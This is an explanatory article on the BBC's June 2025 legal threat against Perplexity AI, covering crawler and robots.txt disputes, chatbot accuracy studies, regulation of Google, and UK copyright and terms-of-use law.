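# The BBC's June 2025 legal threat against Perplexity AI

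## Perplexity, the BBC and news publishers before June 2025

In June 2025 the British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) threatened legal action against Perplexity AI, an American AI search company. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, the BBC demanded that the company stop using BBC content, delete what it held and propose compensation for what it had already used. The BBC had never before taken such a step against an AI company, according to its news report. American publishers had been sending Perplexity legal letters for a year by then, and those exchanges had already covered much of the BBC's dispute with the company.

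Srinivas, who had worked as an AI researcher at OpenAI and Google, founded Perplexity with three others in August 2022. The company calls its product an "answer engine", which searches the web and writes an answer with links to its sources instead of returning a list of pages as an ordinary search engine does. Chief business officer Dmitry Shevelenko told the trade paper Press Gazette that users asked more than 250 million questions in a single month of mid-2024, compared with 500 million in all of 2023 (Tobitt, *Perplexity to share ad revenue with signed-up publishers after flurry of criticism*, 2024). By June 2025 investors valued the company at $14 billion.

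The BBC is Britain's national broadcaster and one of the world's largest news organisations. Households that watch television provide most of its funding through a licence fee, and it has to meet strict editorial standards of accuracy and impartiality. *Levelling the playing field*, an article from the British think tank IPPR, describes it as the UK's most trusted news source. A chatbot that garbles the BBC's reporting can damage that trust, even where no advertising revenue is at stake.

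### How an answer engine handles a news question

Perplexity answers questions using a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Crawlers, which are programs that automatically visit web pages and copy their content, first go over large parts of the web. Perplexity builds an index from what they collect, a database of what is on which page. When a reader asks why a rail strike has ended, for example, Perplexity's software searches the index for relevant pages and retrieves their text or a summary of it. It passes that material and the question to a language model, which uses the material to write a short answer. The reader sees the answer with links to the source pages.

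In training, by contrast, a developer runs a model over enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts text well. The finished model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training text, but it has no store of articles to search. A witness before a UK parliamentary committee used this distinction to argue that developers should not have to license text from the open web, saying that training finds statistical relationships between words and that a model is "not an information retrieval system". Even if that argument holds for training, it does not apply to an answer engine, which is an information retrieval system.

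Perplexity uses foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta instead of building its own. It "post-trains" them, which means training the finished models a little further, to make them better summarisers. Srinivas explained this to the Associated Press (O'Brien, *Jeff Bezos-backed Perplexity AI wants to upend search business*, 2024). The company therefore does some training, but in correspondence with The New York Times it denied using crawled content from the Times or anyone else to fine-tune other companies' models.

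A publisher can object to Perplexity's use of an article even if nobody has trained a model on it. The crawler copies the article, the index may store some of it, the model receives the text when a question calls for it, and the answer may repeat its wording. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Top Lawyer Bristles at Reddit, Amazon Litigation* makes the same distinction, reporting that the copyright claims against Perplexity concern how it processes other people's content for retrieval. The distinction also affects what a publisher can usefully demand, because Perplexity can delete an article from an index, but an article is hard to remove from a trained model.

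Shevelenko told Tobitt that people came to Perplexity with specific questions, averaging about ten words, and that the company saw no sign in its data that news sites were losing traffic. He published no figures. But the company's own marketing promised reliable answers with "no need to click on different links", in a blog post that Gizmodo quoted in June 2024.

### Robots.txt and Perplexity's two agents

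The Robots Exclusion Protocol, proposed in 1994, lets websites ask crawlers to stay out. A site publishes a text file called robots.txt that lists crawlers by name and the pages each should not visit. A crawler whose operator follows the protocol fetches this file first and skips those pages. A site can ask Perplexity's main crawler to stay out entirely with two lines, one naming the crawler and one disallowing every page.

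A robots.txt file is only a request. Unless the site has some other barrier, an operator who ignores the file can still fetch its pages. In a paper for an internet-standards workshop, the BBC pointed out that publishers have to spot and block each new AI crawler as it appears, and that a crawler identifies itself by a name its operator chooses and can easily fake. A publisher can also set its server to refuse a crawler outright, which is known as a hard block. But the server has to recognise the crawler, usually by its declared name or network address, so a crawler with a false name and an unlisted address can get through.

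The internet security company Cloudflare notes in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that Perplexity declares two agents, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They serve different purposes, and robots.txt applies differently to each.

PerplexityBot builds Perplexity's index. On its help page, Perplexity promises that this crawler will not index the full or partial text of any site that disallows it, though it may still index a blocked page's domain, headline and "a brief factual summary". Another agent, Perplexity-User, fetches a page live when someone asks about it or clicks on a citation. According to Temso's *Perplexity-User*, an entry in a commercial directory of crawlers, robots.txt rules generally do not stop this agent, because it acts on a user's direct request. The entry is a second-hand account of Perplexity's documentation and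 not the strongest authority, but if it is right, the promise covers only indexing, and Perplexity may still fetch pages from a site that has disallowed PerplexityBot when it answers a question.

Perplexity writes on its help page that users could once have it summarise a blocked page by giving it the address, but that it disabled the feature "to prevent misuse". This seems hard to reconcile with an agent that generally ignores robots.txt. It was also unsettled whether a file meant for crawlers should apply to software acting for a single reader. Techdirt's *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (2024) raised the question that summer and called for a clearer standard.

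### The complaints of 2024

The first complaint came from Forbes. On 6 June 2024 it published a story about a secretive drone project run by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Perplexity had its own version a day later, according to an article by the Forbes editor Randall Lane, quoted in Language Log's *AI plagiarism again*. The version appeared in Pages, a new feature that turned a user's questions into a formatted article. Lane found "eerily similar wording, some entirely lifted fragments", and no credit to Forbes beyond a tiny icon among the sources. Perplexity also sent its subscribers a notification about the piece and made an AI-voiced podcast from it. Lane complained that the YouTube version of the podcast outranked everything by Forbes on the subject in Google's search results.

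Forbes's general counsel wrote to Srinivas on 13 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2024), based on a copy of the letter, lists the demands: remove the articles, hand over the advertising revenue they had earned, and promise in writing not to use Forbes content for AI-generated articles again. Srinivas conceded that sources should be easier to find, and Perplexity made them more prominent. He also told the Associated Press that "our engine is not training on anyone else's content", according to O'Brien. This did not address Forbes's complaint, which was about an article that Perplexity had published and could have produced word for word without training on Forbes's text.

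Later in June, Wired and a developer, Robb Knight, reported that Perplexity was accessing pages that robots.txt put off limits, using a network address missing from its public list. Gizmodo noted that Wired had blocked Perplexity's crawler earlier in the year but could still get summaries of its own articles. Some of the summaries were wrong, including one that falsely stated that a California police officer had committed a crime.

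Srinivas replied in an interview in Fast Company Middle East's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas responds to plagiarism and infringement accusations*. "Perplexity is not ignoring the Robot Exclusions Protocol and then lying about it," he said. He said the crawler Wired had detected belonged to another company that provided crawling and indexing services to Perplexity. He would not name the company, citing a non-disclosure agreement. Asked whether Perplexity had told it to stop crawling Wired, he said, "It's complicated." He added that the protocol was "not a legal framework".

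The denial concerns whose crawler it was and leaves Wired's main finding largely intact, since text from pages that Wired had closed to Perplexity was still reaching Perplexity's users. Amazon, whose cloud service Perplexity used, also looked into the scraping reports. Fortune (2024) reported Perplexity's response that it had checked and that services under its control were not breaking Amazon's terms. Like the earlier denial, this statement did not cover suppliers.

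Perplexity then changed its rules. By the end of July, Shevelenko was telling Tobitt that the company no longer added any text from a disallowed site to its index, even when the text came through a third party. He called this "a natural evolution" and denied that it was a response to Wired. Summaries of pages from those sites could remain in the index. Shevelenko insisted that Perplexity never looked at the text itself, which leaves it unclear who or what had read the pages to summarise them.

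He was speaking at the launch of the Perplexity Publishers' Program on 30 July 2024, which Perplexity had planned for June but postponed after the bad press. The first partners included Time, Der Spiegel, Fortune and The Texas Tribune. Partners would get a share of the ad revenue from answers that drew on their articles. Shevelenko told Digiday the share would be at least a double-digit percentage for each article cited. Partners also got a year of Perplexity's business subscription for their staff and access to its search technology. Shevelenko said publishers had "nothing to lose".

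Publishers had little to collect at that point because Perplexity had not yet introduced the advertising whose revenue it had promised to share. The programme also based payments on citations rather than paying a licence fee for copying. Perplexity did not accept that it needed a licence, and Shevelenko maintained that its practices fell under fair use, the broad American defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He invited Forbes and Condé Nast, the owner of Wired, to join, although both had reportedly sent legal letters. More than a dozen further publishers had signed up by December, including The Independent and the Los Angeles Times.

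The New York Times took a harder line. Its lawyers' cease-and-desist letter of 2 October, Rothwell Figg's *Your Unlawful Use of New York Times Content* (2024), quotes Perplexity's assurances that it was not training foundation models and dismisses them as beside the point. The Times objected to retrieval, which Perplexity's reply had not mentioned, and to the resulting summaries, which the lawyers considered substitutes for the articles. According to the letter, the Times had disallowed PerplexityBot in its robots.txt file in February and hard-blocked it in April, but its content was still appearing in Perplexity on 2 October. The lawyers asked how this was happening, and specifically about outside crawlers and Microsoft's Bing search index. Those are the obvious candidates, because a publisher that blocks Perplexity does not automatically block others who might pass its pages on.

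The letter's second ground, which the BBC would also use, was that the Times's terms of service prohibit scraping and any use of its content in AI systems without permission. According to Law360's *NYT Says Perplexity Violating IP Law, AI Firm Claims Fair Use* (2024), Perplexity answered that it was lawfully indexing web pages and surfacing facts. This reply addressed retrieval but did not explain how Perplexity had obtained the pages despite the block. Later that month Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity without further correspondence.

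### What the BBC had already done about AI

In October 2023 the BBC announced that it had blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free archive of web pages many developers use to train AI models (DailyAI, *BBC blocks ChatGPT bot, explores Gen AI to create content*, 2023). Sometime before June 2025 it also disallowed two of Perplexity's crawlers, presumably the two that the company declares.

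In 2026, IPPR judged the BBC's blocking "largely self-defeating" without regulation to back it. ChatGPT, which could not access the BBC's site, still answered questions about BBC reporting but drew on secondary sources, which made errors more likely. Perplexity continued to cite the BBC despite the block.

In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that the BBC was also in talks about selling technology companies access to its archives for AI training, and sources told the paper that Amazon was one of the companies it had met (Robson, 2024, *BBC in talks to sell archive to tech companies*). The BBC replied that it had "no agreement with any organisation" to use its archive for training commercial models, which does not rule out talks. It confirmed that it was considering building its own language model, for internal use only (James, 2024, *Britain's BBC considers building in-house AI model*).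 If the Financial Times's sources were right, the BBC did not object in principle to AI companies using its work, provided that they asked and paid.

In October 2024 the BBC began registering its news website for copyright in the United States, which affects what it could claim in an American court. In January 2025 it persuaded Apple, without going to court, to suspend an iPhone feature that used AI to summarise groups of notifications. The feature had been producing false headlines for alerts from the BBC News app. In February the BBC published a study of how accurately four AI chatbots, including Perplexity, handled its news.

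## The letter of June 2025 and Perplexity's reply

The Financial Times disclosed the letter on 20 June 2025, and the BBC confirmed the newspaper's account to Reuters. The letter's text does not appear to be public, apart from the passages that journalists have quoted.

Nair and Mehar reported for Reuters, in *BBC threatens legal action against AI startup Perplexity over content scraping*, that the BBC wanted Perplexity to stop scraping its content (extracting it automatically and in bulk), delete the copies it held and submit "a proposal for financial compensation". If Perplexity refused, they wrote, the BBC might seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The BBC apparently left it to Perplexity to suggest a sum.

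The Financial Times led with the allegation that Perplexity had used BBC content to train its "default AI model". The BBC's own news report led with the claim that Perplexity's chatbot was reproducing BBC content "verbatim", and did not mention the default model. The Financial Times reported that Perplexity had to delete the copies used to train AI systems, while the BBC reported that it had to delete any BBC content it held, which would include text in its search index. The Professional Publishers Association, which represents over 300 British media brands, responded to the letter by condemning bots that scrape articles "to train their models without permission or payment". The allegation of verbatim copying is harder for Perplexity to answer than the one about training, though training got much of the attention.

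### Training, copying and the blocked crawlers

The BBC wrote that it had evidence of the training, according to TVBEurope's *BBC reportedly tells Perplexity AI to cease and desist content scraping*, but the published quotations do not describe that evidence. Perplexity called the claims "manipulative and opportunistic" and said the BBC had "a fundamental misunderstanding of technology, the internet and intellectual property law". The quoted parts of its statement do not explain what Perplexity thought the BBC had misunderstood. Perplexity may have meant a point it makes on its website, that it builds no foundation models and therefore does not use website content to pre-train them.

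A company can train a model without doing pre-training, the long first stage that produces a general-purpose model. The Decoder's *BBC threatens Perplexity with legal action over alleged unauthorized use* identifies Perplexity's in-house model, Sonar, as the default model in the BBC's accusation. Abdullahi (2025), in *‘Manipulative and Opportunistic’*, recounts that a source familiar with the company told the Financial Times that the in-house model was a refined version of Meta's Llama. Refining usually means post-training, so Perplexity could be right that it builds no foundation models and still have used BBC articles to refine Sonar. In 2024, Perplexity told The New York Times that it did not fine-tune other companies' models on crawled content. That denial addresses the accusation more directly, but it does not appear in the quoted replies to the BBC.

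If Sonar's training data did include BBC articles, Meta rather than Perplexity may have put them there when it trained Llama. BBC sentences in an answer do not prove that anyone trained a model on them, because retrieval can also supply the text. The point about foundation models does not address copying through retrieval.

The allegation of verbatim copying fits retrieval better than training. Some of the copied passages came from recently published articles, according to heise online's *Content scraping*, which draws on the Financial Times. A model cannot reproduce an article written after its training ended unless software supplies the text. If the BBC's examples are accurate, Perplexity was obtaining current BBC pages or copies of them.

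The BBC also pointed out that links to its website appeared in Perplexity's results. Perplexity's published rules allow it to list blocked pages, so the links show little. But word-for-word passages, if they came from the index, are hard to reconcile with its promise not to index the text of blocked pages.

The BBC wrote that it had disallowed two of Perplexity's crawlers and that Perplexity "is clearly not respecting robots.txt". The public evidence does not justify "clearly". One of the disallowed crawlers may have visited the BBC's pages anyway, but the text could also have come from an outside supplier, from another website that had republished the article, or through Perplexity-User, which reportedly does not treat robots.txt as binding. The BBC's server logs might rule out some of these explanations, but the published quotations include nothing from the logs.

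Perplexity does not seem to have answered this allegation directly. The BBC's report instead cited a denial from Srinivas's interview with Fast Company a year earlier.

The BBC also complained that Perplexity was undermining the BBC's services, The Decoder reports. People who get the substance of a BBC article from Perplexity have less reason to open it on the BBC's site, but the number of readers the BBC lost this way is unknown.

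### "Google's illegal monopoly"

In a one-sentence statement to the BBC, Perplexity claimed that the broadcaster "will do anything to preserve Google's illegal monopoly". The company did not explain what Google had to do with the dispute and offered no further comment. *Perplexity AI, BBC spat pits copyright against Google monopoly accusations* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the trade publication MLex received the same statement. In the version the Financial Times quoted, Perplexity said the BBC was doing this "for its own self-interest".

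The phrase "illegal monopoly" refers to an August 2024 ruling by Amit Mehta, a US federal judge, that Google had broken antitrust law by maintaining its monopoly in general search. Google had been paying Apple and other companies billions of dollars a year to make it the default search engine on phones and in browsers, which made it hard for rivals to reach users. The ruling therefore supports the phrase, but the unlawful conduct lay in those contracts, not in anything a news publisher had done.

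heise online guesses that Perplexity had in mind Google's agreements to pay media companies for using their work in its news products. That would give publishers a stake in Google's success, but the article offers no evidence that such a deal influenced the BBC.

Perplexity could have made a better argument, because the BBC may well have helped Google by blocking Perplexity's crawler. A publisher loses little by blocking Perplexity. Refusing AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, was much harder, because Google could use the pages its crawler had collected for ordinary search. IPPR considered opting out "almost impossible" for publishers who still wanted to appear in Google's search results. If many publishers blocked Perplexity but had to let Google in, Google would have better material for its summaries than its smaller rival had for its answers.

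Most of the evidence suggests that the BBC did not intend to help Google, even if Google benefited. In its February 2025 study of four AI assistants, the BBC wrote that it ordinarily blocked all of them, including Google's Gemini, which performed worst in the study. Publishers also object to Google's summaries. The Financial Times has reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving through search, a figure quoted in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters.

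Still, the BBC's threat against Perplexity is a little awkward, because its own study had found more fault with Google. If the BBC can prove that Perplexity copied its content verbatim and ignored its blocks on crawlers, that could justify the choice.

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) addressed part of the imbalance by giving Google "strategic market status" in general search. This means that Google has substantial and entrenched market power there and that the CMA can set rules for its conduct. The CMA notes that the status does not imply anti-competitive behaviour, so it is not equivalent to the American ruling.

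On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed the first of these rules. Google must let publishers withhold their content from its AI features, and it may not demote them in ordinary search results for doing so. The CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026) lists the uses a publisher can refuse, including training and "grounding", which means basing an answer on retrieved pages or checking it against them, much as Perplexity does. The rule covers the Gemini assistant as well as AI Overviews. Google must also attribute publishers' content clearly and report how often users see it and click through.

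The BBC pushed for a stricter rule than the CMA first proposed. The original proposal did not cover fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and many publishers warned that Google could use fine-tuning to get around an opt-out. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the BBC was among those who argued that publishers needed control over fine-tuning to bargain properly, and the final rule includes that control. The BBC also asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding. It made these requests after sending Perplexity the letter, so they don't establish what it wanted in June 2025, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that it would "do anything" for Google.

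Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to let publishers opt out page by page. *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

The rule applies only to Google, so British publishers can now turn to a regulator to stay out of Google's AI answers but must still rely on robots.txt, technical blocks and the courts to stay out of Perplexity's. The CMA also hopes the rule will help Google's competitors by "levelling the playing field on access to publisher content". Perplexity could have made a similar argument, which would have been better than the one it made.

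Perplexity's larger problem is reaching users, which the publisher rule does not help with. In March 2026 the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University (KGI, 2026) told the CMA that the regulator's proposals at that stage would do little to open up distribution channels or give competitors important data. In September the CMA consulted on a screen in Google's Chrome browser that would require users to choose a search service. The screen would have 12 slots and be open to AI assistants (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*). In late October the CMA was still analysing the responses (CMA, 2026, *Google’s general search services*).

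### The BBC's accuracy evidence

In the letter, the BBC also complained about damage to its reputation. It cited its February study and argued that some of Perplexity's answers fell short of the BBC Editorial Guidelines on accuracy and impartiality. It wrote that this was "highly damaging to the BBC" because it undermined the trust of licence-fee payers.

The guidelines bind the BBC and not Perplexity, so an answer that falls short of them is not in itself a wrong. The argument depends on readers blaming the BBC for mistakes that a chatbot makes while citing it. BBC research that the EBU cites offers some support for this. In it, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, though they may not react as they expect.

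For the February study, the BBC put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024. It based the questions on topics people had been searching for on Google, such as "Is vaping bad for you?", and began each one with the instruction "Use BBC News sources where possible." Forty-five BBC journalists with expertise in the subjects then reviewed 362 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They rated the answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, impartiality, context and how they represented BBC content. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

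The journalists found at least one significant issue in 51% of the answers. Press reports give three different figures for Perplexity, because they describe different things:

- The 17% in most coverage of the letter is the share of Perplexity's answers that significantly misrepresented the BBC content they used, or 14 of the 83 answers in the study's results table.
- heise online gives 23%, but the study's 23 is a number of answers and not a percentage. It counts the answers with significant accuracy problems, which made up about 28% of the 83.
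- The figure of just over 40% is the share with a significant issue of any kind, which Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, took from the study's chart.

On this last and broadest measure, Perplexity did best of the four and Gemini did worst, at more than 60%. But ChatGPT had fewer significant accuracy problems than Perplexity and misrepresented BBC content slightly less often. Perplexity also had the largest share of answers with at least a minor inaccuracy, about 81%. Unlike the others, it cited the BBC in every answer, so readers would see any errors alongside the BBC's name.

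Some of the mistakes were serious. Perplexity dated the disappearance of the broadcaster Michael Mosley to October 2024, although he had died in June. It also misquoted a tribute from the family of the singer Liam Payne, replacing "funny" with "loving" in the phrase "kind, funny and brave soul". In an answer about Iran's attack on Israel, it called Israel's actions "aggressive" and cited a BBC article that had not described them that way.

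The BBC had an interest in the study's outcome and used its own staff as judges. Hiding the assistants' names protected against bias towards one company, but not against a general dislike of chatbots. A small check found only moderate agreement between reviewers. The assistants were also told to use BBC sources, so the study is a poor guide to how often ordinary users see distorted BBC reporting.

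The BBC lifted its blocks on the AI companies' crawlers for the study, so the results are evidence that Perplexity distorted BBC journalism, but not that it obtained any without permission.

The BBC and the EBU ran a larger test in May and June 2025, shortly before the letter became public, and published the results in October. Twenty-two public broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. They put 30 common questions to the same four assistants, this time using the free versions. Their journalists evaluated 2,709 answers and found significant issues in 45% of them. Perplexity again had the lowest rate, at 30%.

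| Share of answers with significant issues | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024: accuracy | 21% | 31% | 46% | 28% |
| December 2024: representation of BBC content | 15% | 27% | 34% | 17% |
| May–June 2025: sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| May–June 2025: any issue | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |

The two tests are not directly comparable, but the second report compares the BBC's own results from each. The share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Perplexity improved on sourcing but not on accuracy. This comparison is also limited, because the BBC used Perplexity's paid version in the first test and reviewed only 237 answers from all four assistants in the second.

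Perplexity was still getting quotations wrong. When the BBC asked why Birmingham's refuse collectors had gone on strike, it gave two quotations that the reviewers could not find anywhere and altered a third, attributing them to the Unite union and the city council. In another answer, the American broadcaster NPR noted that Perplexity had not used quotation marks to separate direct quotes from paraphrase, which NPR thought could count as plagiarism. The missing quotation marks are closer to the BBC's complaint about verbatim copying, but here too the broadcasters had removed their blocks beforehand.

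All these results describe products from 2024 and 2025, and AI companies have since replaced the underlying models. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared by December 2026. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard ran a different test in 2026, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This is encouraging about propaganda, but the test did not measure how faithfully a chatbot reports what a BBC article says.

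## The copyright and terms-of-use claims under UK law

The BBC wrote that Perplexity's conduct was "copyright infringement in the UK and breach of the BBC's terms of use". This is the only sentence on the letter's legal basis that journalists have quoted. The copyright claim doesn't require any agreement between the BBC and Perplexity, but it covers only what happens in the UK. The terms-of-use claim could also cover copying abroad, but only if Perplexity agreed to the terms.

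### What the BBC would have to prove

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the BBC would have to show that it owns the copyright in an article and that Perplexity copied the article or communicated it to the public without permission. Ownership is simple to prove for articles by BBC staff and less so for text from news agencies. Copying includes storing text electronically, even for a moment. Communicating includes putting text online for people to access when they choose. In either case, Perplexity must have used the whole article or a "substantial part" of it in the UK.

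A substantial part can be very short. Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers and gave its clients each search term with the five words on either side. In 2009 the EU's Court of Justice held that even these 11-word extracts could infringe copyright if they expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The ruling predates Brexit, so English trial judges still follow it, though the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court may depart from it. Copyright does not protect facts, so Perplexity is free to report that a rail strike has ended, but it may infringe copyright if it uses the BBC's words to do so.

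English courts applied *Infopaq* to online news in the Meltwater litigation. Meltwater monitored newspaper websites for business clients and sent them headlines and short extracts. The High Court in 2010 and the Court of Appeal in 2011 held that a headline could be a literary work in its own right, that the extracts could be substantial parts of the articles, and that the clients needed a licence.

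The clients' trade association then asked the Supreme Court a narrower question, whether the Act's exception for temporary copies covers the copies a computer makes while someone browses a web page (Stickler and Hopkins, 2013, *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd*). The Supreme Court thought it did, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2014. That protects people who read a page on screen, but Meltwater still needed a licence for its own copying.

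### A worked example

Suppose the BBC publishes a story about the end of a rail strike. An hour later, someone in Leeds asks Perplexity why the trains are running again, and the answer repeats three sentences of the story word for word and links to it. Software may have copied the story at four points to produce that answer, and Perplexity needs a defence for each copy that falls under UK law.

When Perplexity's crawler, or a supplier's, downloads a BBC page, its operator makes a copy on the server that receives it. If that server is in Virginia, the copy is outside the UK Act, even though the page came from a British website. Cloud companies also run data centres in Britain, so the BBC would need Perplexity's records to find out where the copy was made.

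For a copy made in Britain, Perplexity could try the temporary-copies exception. Under the 1988 Act, the copy must be "transient or incidental" and an integral and essential part of a technological process. Its sole purpose must be to enable an intermediary to transmit the work over a network or to enable a lawful use, and it must have no economic significance of its own. A download that software deletes within seconds might qualify. A separate exception for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material, covers only non-commercial research.

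If Perplexity stores the story's text in its index, it makes a more lasting copy, which is the hardest to defend as temporary. In *Infopaq*, the Court of Justice required the process to delete the copy automatically, without a person deciding to, whereas a search company keeps text because it may need it again. But the index may well be in the United States too, in which case the weakness of the defence does not matter in an English court.

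If Perplexity runs the language model itself, it makes the copy of the text that goes into the model. If it sends the text to another company's model, that company's servers also make a copy. Unless someone logs the input, the copy may last only seconds, which fits the temporary-copies exception better than a longer-lasting copy would. But the exception requires a lawful use, and if the answer infringes copyright, Perplexity can hardly argue that the copy existed only to enable one.

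Perplexity's three-sentence answer reaches a reader in Leeds, so this part of the BBC's case depends least on where the servers are. English courts treat a foreign website as communicating to the public in the UK if it targets people there. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld most of a ruling against TuneIn, an American internet radio service, on that basis. Perplexity had signed up The Independent as a partner, which would make it awkward to deny any interest in British readers. It could still argue that an answer written for one person is not a communication to "the public", or that the user rather than the company caused the copying. No English court seems to have decided either point for a chatbot.

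### The European case on chatbots and news

The EU's Court of Justice is considering these questions in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's Gemini. The court's adviser, Advocate General Szpunar (2026), analysed the copies made during retrieval separately from the chatbot's answer, much as in the Leeds example. He considered retrieval an online use of a press publication and concluded that some of the technical copies may need permission, depending on the circumstances.

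Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* reports the finding that a chatbot's real-time reuse of news may infringe publishers' rights. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* concludes that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles. Bonadio and Guadamuz's Google-funded study, *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), argues that paraphrases within "very short extracts" are outside the special right that EU law gives press publishers. Three sentences copied word for word are not a paraphrase, though they are arguably short.

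A win for the Hungarian publisher would be of only limited use to the BBC. The court had not ruled by early December 2026, and Britain never adopted the press publishers' right. English judges may take account of new EU rulings but do not have to follow them. However, the case also concerns the ordinary rights to copy works and make them available to the public, which British and EU law both derive from a 2001 directive.

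### Fair dealing

Perplexity's other likely defence for the answer is fair dealing, the set of exceptions in British law for listed purposes. Unlike American fair use, fair dealing covers only those purposes, and the defendant must also show that the use was fair. Each exception in the 1988 Act is separate, so Perplexity could fail on quotation and still succeed on news reporting.

The quotation exception requires a published work, an acknowledgement of the source and an extract no longer than necessary for its purpose. A link to the BBC would help with the acknowledgement. But in 2019 the Court of Justice held that a quotation has to enter into some kind of dialogue with the work, for example by illustrating a point or allowing a comparison. An answer that uses the BBC's sentences as its own explanation of the strike does neither. If it also leaves out the quotation marks, as NPR found Perplexity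 doing in the 2025 broadcasters' test, it is doubtful that the answer counts as a quotation.

The news reporting defence looks more promising, since the end of a strike is plainly a current event. Judges consider how much the defendant took and, above all, whether the use competes with the owner's. In 2016 the High Court rejected the defence for an app whose users shared eight-second clips of cricket broadcasts, because the clips were there to be enjoyed in themselves rather than to inform a report. A Perplexity answer that people read instead of the BBC's story has a similar problem.

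Perplexity could point out that Meltwater's clients failed with the same defence partly because their monitoring reports were not for the public, whereas anyone can use Perplexity. The BBC would also find it harder to show lost sales than a newspaper with a paywall would, because it does not charge British readers for its articles.

The BBC probably has the stronger argument over three copied sentences. Its argument would be much weaker if Perplexity had only restated the facts in its own words, so the copyright claim depends heavily on the allegation of verbatim copying.

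### Why the training claim is harder

A developer can train a model entirely abroad and then offer it to British users over the internet. That possibility defeated the main part of the claim in the High Court case *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty, which licenses photographs, accused the British company Stability AI of scraping millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Getty dropped the training claim shortly before closing submissions. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, recorded that Getty had accepted there was no evidence of any training in the UK. Getty also dropped its copyright claim over the images the model produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples.

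Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in an "infringing copy", even if someone else made it. An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because Stability had copied Getty's photographs while making it.

The High Court accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as the file of numbers that makes up a model. But it held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy, and Stable Diffusion had never contained one. The judge accepted expert evidence that the model could not have stored all its training images. An early version's file was 3.44 gigabytes, while a dataset used to train it was about 220 terabytes.

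The experts also agreed that such models can memorise individual images, but Getty did not allege that this had happened to any of its pictures. A publisher that could get a language model to recite its articles with retrieval switched off would therefore have an argument that Getty did not make.

In December 2025 Smith allowed Getty to appeal, saying that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the meaning of "infringing copy". According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, Getty argues that the court gave too little weight to the statute's explicit wording, which concerns how an article was made. The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* had reported it would, but no ruling seems to have appeared by early December.

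Even a win for Getty might not help the BBC. People could download Stable Diffusion to computers in Britain, which the High Court was prepared to treat as importing it. Stability also offered the model through a website, but Getty accepted that this did not count as importing it, because the model stayed on servers abroad. Perplexity's users likewise reach its Sonar model through a website or an app. To win on training, the BBC would probably have to prove that Perplexity copied its articles for that purpose on machines in Britain.

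The case leaves the BBC's better claims open. Smith had the court's order record that Getty had pursued its direct infringement claims until closing submissions and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them. English law therefore still has no ruling on whether training in Britain infringes copyright, or on when an AI system's output does. Getty pursued those claims "at vast expense", in the judge's words, which is also a warning about the cost of bringing them.

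### Can website terms bind a crawler?

A contract claim would avoid several of these problems. Perplexity could be liable even if it had not taken a substantial part of an article, and the location of the copying might not matter. However, the BBC would need to show that Perplexity had accepted its terms.

A person can be bound by a contract without signing it. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a car park, because large signs set out the terms and the driver accepted them by parking. A crawler's operator could accept a website's terms in much the same way. The weak point is notice, because many sites put their terms behind a link at the foot of the page. A person may overlook them there, a crawler has no need to process them, and a robots.txt file does not set out a contract.

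In a closely similar case in 2011, a Canadian court held that a property-search company was bound by the terms of an estate agent's website because the company knew of them and kept taking listings anyway. English judges may find that persuasive, though they need not follow it. On the same reasoning, the BBC's claim is stronger for anything Perplexity collected after receiving the letter, because from then on Perplexity could not deny knowing about the terms.

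Perplexity would have a good defence to the terms-of-use claim if it had obtained the text from a supplier or another website rather than from the BBC's own site. A supplier's agreement with the BBC does not bind the supplier's customer, and a website that republished the story has its own terms. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also makes a contract term unenforceable where it would prevent quotation that the fair-dealing exception allows. The BBC would have to prove its loss, which might be no more than a reasonable licence fee.

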